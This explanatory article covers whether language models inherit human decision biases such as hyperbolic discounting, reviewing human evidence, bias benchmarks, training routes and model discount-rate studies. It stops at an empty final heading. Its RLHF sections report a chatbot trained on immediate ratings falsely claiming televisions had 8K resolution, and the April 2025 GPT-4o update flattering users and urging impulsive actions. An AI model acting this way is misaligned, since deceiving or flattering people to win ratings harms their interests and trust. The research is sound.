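# Do AI systems reproduce human decision biases such as short-termism?

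## What a decision bias is and how it is measured in a machine

A decision bias is a systematic shift in choices caused by something that should not matter, such as the wording of a question, or a systematic departure from a stated standard of rational choice. Psychologists and economists have described well over a hundred of them in people. For example, an arbitrary number can pull an estimate towards it, and managers keep funding projects that are clearly failing. People also tend to favour near rewards over distant ones, a tendency loosely called short-termism. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text and ratings produced by people. They may therefore pick up the same biases, and researchers have begun to test this by running the psychologists' experiments on them.

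Short-termism is the main bias discussed below. A person offered $100 today or $110 in a week might take the $100. If both payments were a year further away, so that she had to choose between $100 in 52 weeks and $110 in 53, she may well choose the $110. Her answers differ even though both choices offer an extra $10 for waiting one more week. If her tastes stay the same, she will also abandon her plan to wait for the $110 when the year is up, because the $100 will then be available at once.

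### Three discounting formulas

A discount rate measures how fast the value of a reward falls as its delivery recedes into the future; a high rate means impatience. Economists' traditional formula is exponential. If A is the amount, D the delay in weeks and δ (delta) the fraction of value that survives each week of waiting, then the value today is

V = A × δ^D

With a weekly discount factor of δ = 0.99, $110 in a week is worth $108.90 today, so an exponential chooser waits. Delaying both payments by a year multiplies their values by the same factor, so their order doesn't change and the chooser's plans stay consistent over time. In *Intertemporal Choice*, a review of the field, Ericson and Laibson (2018) describe the exponential model as the profession's working assumption for much of the twentieth century, but a poor description of what people do.

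Hyperbolic discounting fits people's answers better. Its simplest form is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steeply value falls at first. The fall slows as the delay grows, and this is what allows a choice to flip. Take k = 0.15 a week. Then $110 in a week is worth about $96 and loses to $100 today. A year out the two payments are worth about $11.40 and $12.30, so the larger one wins. With these numbers the switch comes when the smaller payment is a little over three weeks away.

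The version that economists use most is quasi-hyperbolic, or beta-delta, discounting. It keeps the exponential formula for everything in the future and adds one penalty, β (beta), for not being now:

V = A if D = 0

V = β × δ^D × A if D is one week or more

When β equals one, this is ordinary exponential discounting. When β is below one, the chooser has a present bias, meaning that she gives extra weight to what happens now, beyond ordinary impatience. Suppose β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 a week. Today, $110 in a week is worth 0.7 × 0.99 × $110, or about $76, so she takes $100 now instead. If both payments are delayed by a year, both are multiplied by 0.7, so β no longer affects the choice. She then compares $100 with 0.99 × $110, or $108.90, and chooses the $110. Economists call this switch a preference reversal.

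A weaker present bias can also produce a preference reversal. *Present bias examples* uses the same two amounts but sets β and δ to 0.95, which makes $110 in a week worth $99.28 now, just less than the immediate $100. With δ at 0.99, the reversal appears only when β is below about 0.92.

### Four things that pass for short-termism

Taking the $100 today might reflect present bias, short-sighted search, impatience or a sensible response to circumstances. Only present bias breaks the rule that plans should stay consistent over time. Short-sighted search fails a different standard, that of choosing good means to one's own ends. The other two break neither.

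Someone with δ = 0.9 a week and no present bias values $110 in a week at $99 today, so she takes $100 now. She also takes the $100 in the year-ahead version, and she does not change her mind when the year is up. She is extremely impatient (she would trade $100 in a year for about 42 cents today), but her choices are consistent. Calling her irrational requires a standard for how much the future ought to count, which the theory of consistent choice does not supply.

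Present bias violates dynamic consistency, which requires that what a person wants now for a later date, in given circumstances, match what she will want when that date arrives. Ericson and Laibson illustrate this with a person deciding whether to exercise or nap. A session brings 8 units of discomfort immediately and 10 units of health later, and β is 0.7 with no other discounting. Today the benefit counts for only 7, less than the discomfort, so she naps. Tomorrow's session looks worthwhile, since 0.7 × (10 − 8) is positive, so she resolves to go. But when tomorrow comes, the discomfort is immediate again, and she naps again. If she foresees this, she may want to restrict her own future choices, like the smoker who flushes her cigarettes down the toilet.

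Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake, and they describe models in which a person with consistent preferences still reverses her choice. For example, she may want fruit next week if she can commit to it now, but know that with a chocolate bar within reach, resisting will take effort and giving in may be the better course. A reversal is therefore strong evidence of trouble in carrying out plans, but it does not show what the trouble is.

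Short-sighted search means choosing the step that looks best now without working out its later consequences. A chess player who takes a pawn and loses her queen three moves later still valued the queen more than the pawn. Economists have a related account of myopia in which people see future rewards only through noise, know this, and so give those rewards less weight in their decisions than they should. Such people would benefit from seeing future rewards more clearly, not from restricting their own later choices. How harshly to judge them depends on how much effort it would have taken to look further ahead.

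Finally, taking the $100 may be sensible. A tenant who faces a $15 late fee tomorrow should take it. More generally, the economist Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1928 that anyone who can borrow and lend at a given interest rate should trade present for future money at that rate, however patient she is about enjoying what it buys.

Risk can reproduce the whole pattern of the opening example, not just justify taking money early. Suppose the chooser has no time preference but doesn't know whether the payer is reliable. There is an even chance that he is completely reliable and an even chance that he is unreliable, with a 20% chance of disappearing each week. The $110 in a week then has an expected value of 0.9 × 110 = $99, so she takes the $100 today. An unreliable payer will almost certainly have disappeared within a year, so $100 in a year is worth about $50 to her and $110 a week later is worth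 about $55, and she chooses the $110. These choices make her look like a hyperbolic discounter. But if the payer is still there after a year, she will have learned that he is reliable, so she will keep to her plan and wait the extra week.

### How solid the human evidence is

People ask for high returns on waiting. In Richard Thaler's 1981 study, which opened this line of research, hypothetical choices implied median annual discount rates of 20 to 30% for delays of three to five years, and of 40 to 345% for a delay of one month, depending on the sums involved. Rates that fall as the delay grows are characteristic of a hyperbolic curve.

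Reversals also appear when researchers ask the same people twice. Ericson and Laibson describe an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which participants chose a snack a week ahead and were unexpectedly allowed to choose again on the day. Among those who made both choices after lunch, 26% picked an unhealthy snack in advance and 70% picked one on the day.

Present bias is much weaker for money. One experiment in their review measured both kinds of reward and found β = 0.97 for money, which is hardly any present bias, and 0.89 for tedious work. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies. After correcting for the tendency to publish striking results, it estimated β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) and 0.750 for other rewards. With β at 0.938 and δ still at 0.99, the $110 in a week from the opening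 example is worth about $102 now, so a chooser with the average β would wait, and there would be no reversal to explain. Ramsey's point may help explain the gap between money and other rewards, because people rarely spend a payment the day it arrives, so their choice of payment date may reveal little about when they want to enjoy things.

There are two replies to doubts about present bias for money. One is that researchers often delayed the "immediate" payment slightly, to make it as convenient as the later one. *How Soon is Now?* tested whether this matters in a laboratory experiment with 494 participants in Kenya, paying some people straight after the session and others at the close of the business day. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, covered 220 estimates from experiments in which people split a sum between two dates.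 They found present bias on average, with wide variation between studies. They also found that this delay affected the results for money.

The other reply is that university students may have little present bias because people with a lot of it are less likely to reach university. In *Present Bias for Monetary and Dietary Rewards*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020) tested 697 low-income Chinese high-school students in their classrooms and estimated β at 0.65 for money, slightly lower than for food. Most studies ask about near and distant pairs of dates in one sitting, which cannot separate a person who will abandon her plan from one who doubts she will be paid. These students instead made the same decisions about the same dates twice, once in advance and once when the earlier date had arrived. They changed their plans the second time, taking 7% more money on the earlier date.

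*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) presents the most serious challenge to the standard interpretation of the hyperbolic curve. It pairs each ordinary question about delayed money with an "atemporal mirror", a question with the same arithmetic but no delay. Instead of valuing $50 paid in twelve months, participants valued $50 "shrunk" twelve times, by 4% each time, with the result payable at once. The correct answer is about $30.60, and any other answer loses money. Impatience and temptation cannot affect the answers, because nobody has to wait.

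The hyperbolic curve still appeared in the mirrors. Participants undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. With real delays, the implied annual rate of impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year; in the mirrors it fell by 4.8 points, 86% as much. When the researchers fitted the beta-delta formula to the mirror answers, they recovered the true δ of 0.96 but also got a β of 0.85, which most economists would have reported as a clear present bias. Answers to the two kinds of question were correlated at 0.34 across 500 participants.

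Other treatments supported this finding. In decisions that participants felt sure of and repeated consistently, impatience fell only a tenth as much as in the rest. Writing the amounts or dates as algebraic expressions made the curve more hyperbolic. One weakness of the comparison with mirrors is that its questions about real delays were hypothetical, but the link between doubt and the hyperbolic shape also appeared in a separate treatment with 500 people who could win real food-delivery vouchers.

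Enke and colleagues still found some present bias. When they delayed both payments by the same four or six months, as in the opening example, people became more patient by about 4 percentage points a year. This effect did not grow with participants' uncertainty, and it ran in the opposite direction in the mirrors. So a modest present bias for money seems to be real, but most of the hyperbolic curve looks like difficulty with compound arithmetic. Several teams have now estimated discount rates for AI models, and a hyperbola fitted to a model's answers could likewise reflect either a preference for the present or arithmetic errors.

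### How a language model is trained and tested

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it piece by piece. Developers usually train one in three stages. Pretraining, by far the largest, adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of mostly human writing. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Human judgement shapes every stage, which is why Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, thought it likely that models would pick up human biases.

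One benchmark contains 30,000 tests covering 30 biases, and each bias appeared in at least some of the 20 models examined. Each test is a small controlled experiment with two prompts that are identical except for the element meant to trigger the bias. The model answers them in separate sessions so that neither answer can influence the other, and it may reason freely before picking an option from a fixed scale.

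For example, their test for anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, uses two prompts. In one version, the neutral prompt casts the model as a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must decide how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service on social media, with options from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The second prompt is identical except for an added question, just before the decision, about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The number 87 was chosen at random and has no bearing on the right budget.

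The bias score turns the two answers into one number between −1 and 1. Let d1 be the distance between the neutral answer and some reference value, and d2 the distance between the second answer and its reference value. Then

score = k × (d1 − d2) / (the larger of d1 and d2)

where k is 1 or −1, whichever makes a positive score mean the human direction. In most of the tests the reference value is zero, and the formula just compares the two answers.

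As an invented example, suppose the reference is the anchor of 87, k is 1, and the model allocates 40% after the neutral prompt and 60% after the prompt with the anchor. These answers are 47 and 27 points from the anchor, so the score is 20/47, or about 0.43. The score is positive because the answer moved towards the anchor, as a person's would. An unchanged answer would score zero. If the second answer had been 30%, the distance would have grown to 57 and the score would be −0.18, which indicates a reversed bias, a shift in the opposite direction from a person's.

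A score's size depends on the reference value and on where the shift falls on the scale. With zero as the reference, the move from 40% to 60% would score 0.33 instead of 0.43. A ten-point shift would then score 0.5 from 10% to 20% but only 0.11 from 80% to 90%. Single tests are also noisy. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picked its options at random. Its scores averaged about zero for every bias, but their typical size, ignoring sign, was 0.54. Only an average over many tests can therefore show the systematic shift that the definition of a bias requires.

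Their test for hyperbolic discounting uses the choice that opened this section. The neutral prompt offers a smaller reward at once or a larger one a little later, and the second prompt moves both into the distant future. A model gets a positive score if it leans towards the smaller reward in the first case and the larger in the second. The model answers each prompt afresh, with no year passing in between, so the test resembles the one-sitting studies of people more closely than the experiment in the Chinese classrooms. A model would also get a positive score if its answers allowed for not knowing how reliable the payer was, as in the earlier example.

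## How training can pass human biases to a model

Each stage of training could carry human biases into a model, but researchers have tested some of the routes much better than others.

### Imitation of human text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text accurately. If people who have just mentioned a large number tend to write down larger estimates, a large number early in a document makes a large estimate later on more likely, and a model that predicts documents well has to reproduce that pattern. *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) argues that biases affect what people write, so a model trained on their writing can inherit them. Similarly, if most people in the training text choose money now over more money later, the model will predict that the next person does too, even if it has no stake in the outcome.

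Text records human behaviour unevenly, though. People rarely write down what is ordinary, and *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which pretrained models overestimated how often uncommon actions occur. Training text also includes textbooks that explain hyperbolic discounting and advise against it. Imitation is therefore a reason to expect some human bias in a model, but it doesn't tell us how much or which biases.

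### Instruction examples

When people write the example answers for instruction tuning, a model may learn their habits of choosing and reasoning. Itzhak and colleagues tested for three biases by giving models the same questions before and after tuning.

The decoy effect occurs when adding an inferior option changes someone's choice between two others. For example, a shopper choosing between two phones may switch to the second after seeing a third that is worse than it in every way. The certainty effect is a preference for guaranteed outcomes. Many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but when both chances are multiplied by four, they prefer the certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, someone may accept the argument "All diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so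 some diamonds are transparent" because they believe the conclusion, even though it does not follow from the premises.

This study uses a simpler score than the one described earlier. It is the share of questions on which the model picks the target answer when the trigger is present, minus the share when the trigger is absent. The target is the option the bias favours or, for belief bias, the correct answer.

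| Bias | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral → Mistral-Instruct | GPT-3 → instruction-tuned → with RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.67 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.00 → 0.19 → 0.21 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.04 → 0.55 → 0.65 |
| Decoy favours the cheaper product | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 | −0.17 → −0.08 → 0.08 |
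| Decoy favours the dearer product | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 | −0.15 → −0.13 → −0.02 |

Certainty and belief scores rose in all three families, while the decoy results were mixed. Flan-T5 already picked the more expensive product almost every time without a decoy, so its decoy score could barely rise. The GPT-3 comparison is harder to interpret than the other two because OpenAI never published everything that changed between versions.

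The low scores of the pretrained models are hard to interpret. GPT-3 nearly always chose whichever product came last in the decoy questions. When the options are shuffled, always choosing the last one selects the target half the time with two products and a third of the time with three. The difference is −0.17, almost exactly GPT-3's score. GPT-3 was not engaging with the question, so its score is weak evidence about whether it had absorbed human tastes. When the researchers gave pretrained Mistral a few unrelated example questions to show it the format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of Mistral-Instruct without examples. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low. The 2023 study therefore left open whether tuning created the biases or merely brought them out.

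### Swapping the instruction data

Two years later, three of the same researchers returned to that question in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025). They studied OLMo-7B and T5-11B, two pretrained models whose makers had published the training data and recipes. Tuning raised belief bias on valid arguments to 0.50 in T5 and lowered it to −0.32 in OLMo.

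The researchers then made two versions of each model, one tuned on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and an assistant, and the other on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Models tuned on Flan should have similar biases if the instruction data creates them, while the two versions of OLMo should have similar biases if pretraining does.

Tuning also depends partly on chance, because a random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the weights being trained. The researchers ran each of the four combinations with three seeds and scored all twelve models on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues. A single run could be very misleading, as three copies of T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring one's own group. Averages over three seeds were steadier, and they correlated with the scores of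 the original, fully tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

The two OLMo models resembled each other. On framing, the effect of different but equivalent wordings on a model's choices, OLMo averaged 0.52 after training on Tulu-2 and 0.47 after Flan, while T5 averaged 0.13 and 0.11. On belief bias with valid arguments, all six OLMo runs scored negative and all six T5 runs scored positive. But T5's tendency to seek information that could not affect its decision differed by training dataset, averaging 0.45 after Flan and only 0.04 after Tulu-2.

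Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and compared how tightly the points clustered when grouped by pretrained model, by instruction data or at random. Their main measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no grouping. It was 0.104 for pretrained model, 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. When they used a standard algorithm to divide the more detailed scores into two groups, with no information about how the models were trained, theSplit matched the pretrained model with two exceptions. The result was the same for six versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other teams had tuned. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments.

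The results don't fully support that conclusion. A silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlapped heavily, with points in different groups on average only 12% further apart than points in the same group. Sorting by instruction data also beat chance when the study used the more detailed scores. The study tuned only a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have limited the effect of the instruction data. The Llama and Mistral versions partly address this concern because their developers had tuned all their weights.

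The two-by-two design also separates only the effects of these two datasets from the effects of these two models. T5 and OLMo differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so "pretraining" here means everything fixed before tuning began, and the experiment cannot show that human writing caused the biases. It also did not vary RLHF, and its models are small and old compared with 2026 systems, which go through far more training after pretraining.

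The study found almost no short-termism whose source it could trace. Average scores for hyperbolic discounting were 0.00 and −0.06 for OLMo and 0.08 and 0.01 for T5. The 0.08 average was due to one run that scored 0.26, while the other two scored zero and −0.03.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) attributes a larger role to the later stages of training. It covers seven biases in which a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, sways the response. Pretrained models almost never followed the cues. The researchers found only a weak trace in them of the internal activity pattern that drives such responses in finished models, and later training amplified it three- to fivefold. The two studies can both be right, since one examined which models resemble each other and the other measured how strongly a bias shows. Models may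 differ in their leanings from pretraining onwards but act on them only once they have learned to respond to requests. The stages also aren't fully separate, since the pretraining data of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model family, included text generated by earlier models that had already been tuned.

### Ratings from biased people

In RLHF, developers usually first fit a reward model, a program that scores answers so that the scores predict which of two people will prefer:

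P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

where rA and rB are the scores. The formula allows for slips, and random slips cancel out over many comparisons. A bias that raters share does not cancel. Suppose 60% of them prefer the more flattering of two equally accurate answers. The flattering one then gets a score about 0.41 higher, as if it were really better.

The next step can magnify this. Developers train the model to score highly, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and training finds the ideal balance, the odds of the flattering answer rise by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would now flatter 98% of the time. These numbers are invented to show how a modest preference among raters could become a near-certainty in the model. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering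 Rationality* (2026) warns that models can reproduce and amplify human biases, and proposes giving less weight to comparisons in which bias is likely.

Real ratings contain systematic errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets tended to go in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The reward model can also add distortions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and language models used as judges disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and they preferred answers with lists and headings 89.5% of the time.

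None of this work measured patience. Some researchers conjecture that RLHF also makes larger models' preferences more human-like, but these ratings concern harm and style and do not show that a rater's discount rate ends up in the model.

### Judging an answer before its consequences are known

The timing of ratings links them more directly to short-termism. A rater usually scores an answer minutes after reading it, while the results of following it may take weeks to appear. Even a perfectly patient rater can only guess at those results, and the answer influences the guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards answers that make their future results sound good.

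*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must choose among three products or buy nothing. Only the chatbot can see the full specifications. The customer's true utility is −1 if she buys a product without the feature and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys a product with the feature, her utility is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price she paid, so the cheapest one scores 1.

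The researchers trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons between conversations. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both customer and rater, so the training used no human ratings. In one version the rater judged right after the conversation, while in the other it was first told whether the simulated purchase met the customer's needs.

When Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings with the main training method, average customer satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Since no outcome scores below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. In one test, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18.

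Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people recruited online. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after learning whether the product was suitable. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
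| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same until they learned the outcome. This is good evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reveal bad advice, though the advice was especially hard to judge here because customers could not check any claims before paying. The training also relied on a simulated rater, whereas commercial developers combine many signals, some of which directly check accuracy.

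Hindsight works here because the outcome depends on the product and the purchase, so the chatbot gains nothing by describing the product falsely. It works only as far as the rater can see. The researchers derive a bound for this. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, a comparison of two advisers can miss the true difference in value by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

where R is the range of possible rewards in one step and γ (gamma) is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 for N = 0, which corresponds to ordinary RLHF. It falls to about 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. Harm that arrives after the simulation ends still goes uncounted.

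Something similar may have happened with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

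Within days, OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small share of users went well, and the company released the update. Such trials look at thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they could miss sycophancy for much the same reason as the new reward.

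The episode is consistent with the hindsight experiment but is weaker evidence. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, made several changes at once, and published no test that isolated the effect of the clicks.

No one found in either case that the model itself discounted the future. The chatbots gave advice that neglected later consequences, and asking them to choose between $100 now and $110 in a week might not reveal that problem. The problem also arose by accident, whereas developers can deliberately train models on short horizons, sometimes hoping to make them safer.

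### Mistaking a weakness for a wish

Some systems learn what people want from their behavior, without asking for ratings. For example, a social network picks posts based on past clicks. The general technique, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to observe someone's choices and work out which goals would make those choices sensible. It usually assumes that people choose well apart from random error, much as the reward-model formula does. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out that if someone smokes every day but wishes to quit, a system that makes this assumption may predict every cigarette correctly and still get her values wrong.

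The main example is Alice, who sets out for lunch in a small grid of streets. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, but passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started, so her route would be odd if she had wanted donuts all along.

Hyperbolic discounting explains the walk. In this model each meal has one value on arrival and another a step later, and Alice divides any value d steps away by 1 + kd. Take k = 1 and some invented values. A donut gives 10 on arrival and −6 afterwards, 4 in total. The cafe gives 2 and then 10, or 12 in total. At the start the nearer donut shop is three steps away, the other four and the cafe six:

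- Nearer donut shop: 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.30
- Donut shop on the route: 10/5 − 6/6 = 1.00
- Cafe: 2/7 + 10/8 = 1.54

So she heads for the cafe. Three steps later the donut shop on her route is one step away and the cafe three:

- Donut shop on the route: 10/2 − 6/3 = 3.00
- Cafe: 2/4 + 10/5 = 2.50

Now Alice goes in. Economists call her "naive" because she did not foresee the change. Beth has the same tastes but is "sophisticated": she knows what would happen at the door, so she takes a longer route to avoid it.

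Evans and colleagues wrote a program that compares many possible versions of Alice. The versions differ in how much they value each place, which places they believe are open, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptation and how randomly they act. The program then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the versions that would be likely to take the observed walk. If Alice knows which places are open, then according to the program she either acts very randomly or is naive and prefers the cafe, though not by enough to resist the donut.

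The difference matters most over repeated visits. The program was given three walks by the same person. Two ended at the donut shop, and one took a longer route to the cafe. It gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the third walk as an error. Of 50 people shown the same walks, 54% also thought she preferred the cafe. The margin of error was seven points either way, so this isn't a clear majority, but it shows that many people don't simply count visits.

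A system that counted visits would acquire a goal Alice does not have. If it pursued that goal consistently, planning her route to the donut shop a week ahead and never reversing itself, it would appear unbiased on every test of dynamic consistency, because Alice's present bias would have become part of its goal. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) demonstrates the harm of mistaking bias for a goal, using a model of people with two decision systems. Treating them as rational led to wrong conclusions about their goals and to "help" that left them worse off.

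Better prediction may not fix this. Steinhardt and Evans note that machine learning is good at matching what it can observe, and nobody observes a person's values directly. Building an assumed bias into the system is also risky, because other explanations often fit the same behavior. Evans and colleagues showed participants a single walk without telling them anything about the walker's tastes or knowledge. The participants mentioned temptation less often than a false belief or a simple preference. Alice might not have known about the nearer branch, or might like the second one better. A system that attributed her lunch to temptation would then steer her away from a meal she wanted. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) warns that assuming the wrong bias can make the results arbitrarily bad, and explores learning people's biases from data instead.

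## Choices between money now and more money later

Since 2023, researchers have asked language models to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. The early studies found models less patient than people, while one from June 2026 found them several times more patient. The models changed in between, but so did the questions and the human figures that researchers used for comparison.

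### Impatient models in 2023 and 2024

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could stand in for people in market research. They told each model to assume it was a survey participant earning tokens. It could have 1,000 tokens in one month, or a larger number between one month and three years after that. The larger number grew with the wait, at an annual interest rate of between 5% and 200%. At 50%, for example, the model chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and 1,500 a year later. Neither payment was immediate, because the researchers wanted to keep present bias out of their estimates.

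GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time, and raising the interest rate from 5% to 200% made almost no difference. Its choices apparently depended on the dates and not the amounts. No discount rate can describe such choices, because a discount rate measures how much extra money would make waiting worthwhile, and offering more had almost no effect. GPT-3.5 was also unreliable, picking the larger payment only 74% of the time when both fell on the same date.

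GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate. To estimate its discount rate, Goli and Singh assumed that it usually, but not always, picked the payment with the higher present value:

P(sooner) = S^(1/μ) / (S^(1/μ) + L^(1/μ))

S and L are the present values of the sooner and later payments, both discounted at the same constant annual rate, and μ (mu) is the noise in the choice. When μ is close to zero, GPT-4 would nearly always choose the payment with the higher present value, and when μ is very large, it would be about equally likely to choose either. The researchers searched for the rate and μ that made GPT-4's actual choices most likely.

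The estimated discount rates were around 170 to 220% a year. At 200%, a token due in a year is worth a third of a token today. Experiments with people over similar periods had all produced rates below 100%. When the questions were in English and used US dollars instead of tokens, GPT-4's rate fell to 119%, still above the 4 to 30% found in earlier dollar experiments with people.

When asked to think step by step before choosing, GPT-4 took the later payment 34.5% of the time, up from 16% without that instruction. Its estimated discount rate fell to roughly 120–150%.

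GPT-4's choices also depended on the language of the question. Goli and Singh tested 22 languages because earlier research had found that speakers of languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe tomorrow in the present tense, tend to save more. GPT-4 chose the later payment slightly more often in those languages, but the differences between individual languages were much larger. It chose the later payment 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian, and the ranking of languages changed when it reasoned before answering. Because the offers were the same in every language, this is a large framing effect. Goli and Singh concluded that asking GPT models directly for people's preferences could be misleading.

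In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested nine models using the format of a 1991 experiment on people by Rachlin, Raineri and Cross. Each model chose between an immediate amount, from $0 to $1,000, and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. The researchers asked every question 100 times and, for each delay, looked for the immediate amount at which the model switched from one option to the other.

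They also set an entry test, which required a model to prefer some money to none, however long the delay, and not to value a payment more because it came later. Six of the nine models failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two versions of Llama 2 sometimes preferred $0 now to a positive sum in the future, which no degree of impatience can explain. The other two models that failed valued some payments more at longer delays.

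That left GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which all discounted future money more steeply than the people in the 1991 experiment. A hyperbola accounted for 99% and 97% of the variation in the two GPT-4 models' switching points, but only 57% of the variation in Gemini's. The finding that every model was less patient than people is therefore based on only three models, and Gemini's estimated discount rate describes its choices poorly.

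Ross and colleagues called the models "much more irrational than rational" in their time discounting, while accepting that no agreed rational rate exists. They found steep discounting, which is compatible with perfectly consistent plans. The answer format may also have made the discounting steeper. It required the model to state its choice before its reason, so the model could not reason in writing before choosing, and in the earlier study GPT-4 had been less patient without such reasoning.

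### A hyperbolic curve in GPT-4o

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) focused on the shape of models' discount curves more than on how patient the models were. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 in one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the future sum that the model valued the same as $1,000 now, and used its reciprocal as a point on the discount curve. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these points.

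Suppose a model treats $1,500 in a year as equal to $1,000 now. If it discounts exponentially, the equivalent amount is multiplied by 1.5 for each year of waiting, so after five years it is 1.5^5 × $1,000, or about $7,594. If it discounts hyperbolically, the amount grows by $500 each year and reaches only $3,500.

GPT-4o's answers followed the hyperbola closely and the exponential curve poorly. Tested models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, also tended to follow a hyperbola more closely. This trend excludes models whose choices were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

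The example also shows why a hyperbola is hard to interpret. Adding the same $500 each year is simple interest. A model that used simple instead of compound interest would produce a perfect hyperbola without any special preference for the present. Enke and colleagues found much the same in people, who produced hyperbolas even when nobody had to wait. Mazeika and colleagues had no comparable control.

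They took the result as a sign that larger models "place considerable weight on future value", because a hyperbola flattens out at long delays. But a hyperbolic chooser can still value distant payments less than an exponential one does. With k = 1 a year, a hyperbolic chooser values a payment five years away at 17% of its amount, while an exponential chooser with a 5% discount rate values it at 78%. To show that large models give more weight to the distant future, a study would have to compare their discount rates as well as the shapes of their curves.

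### Lower rates in newer models

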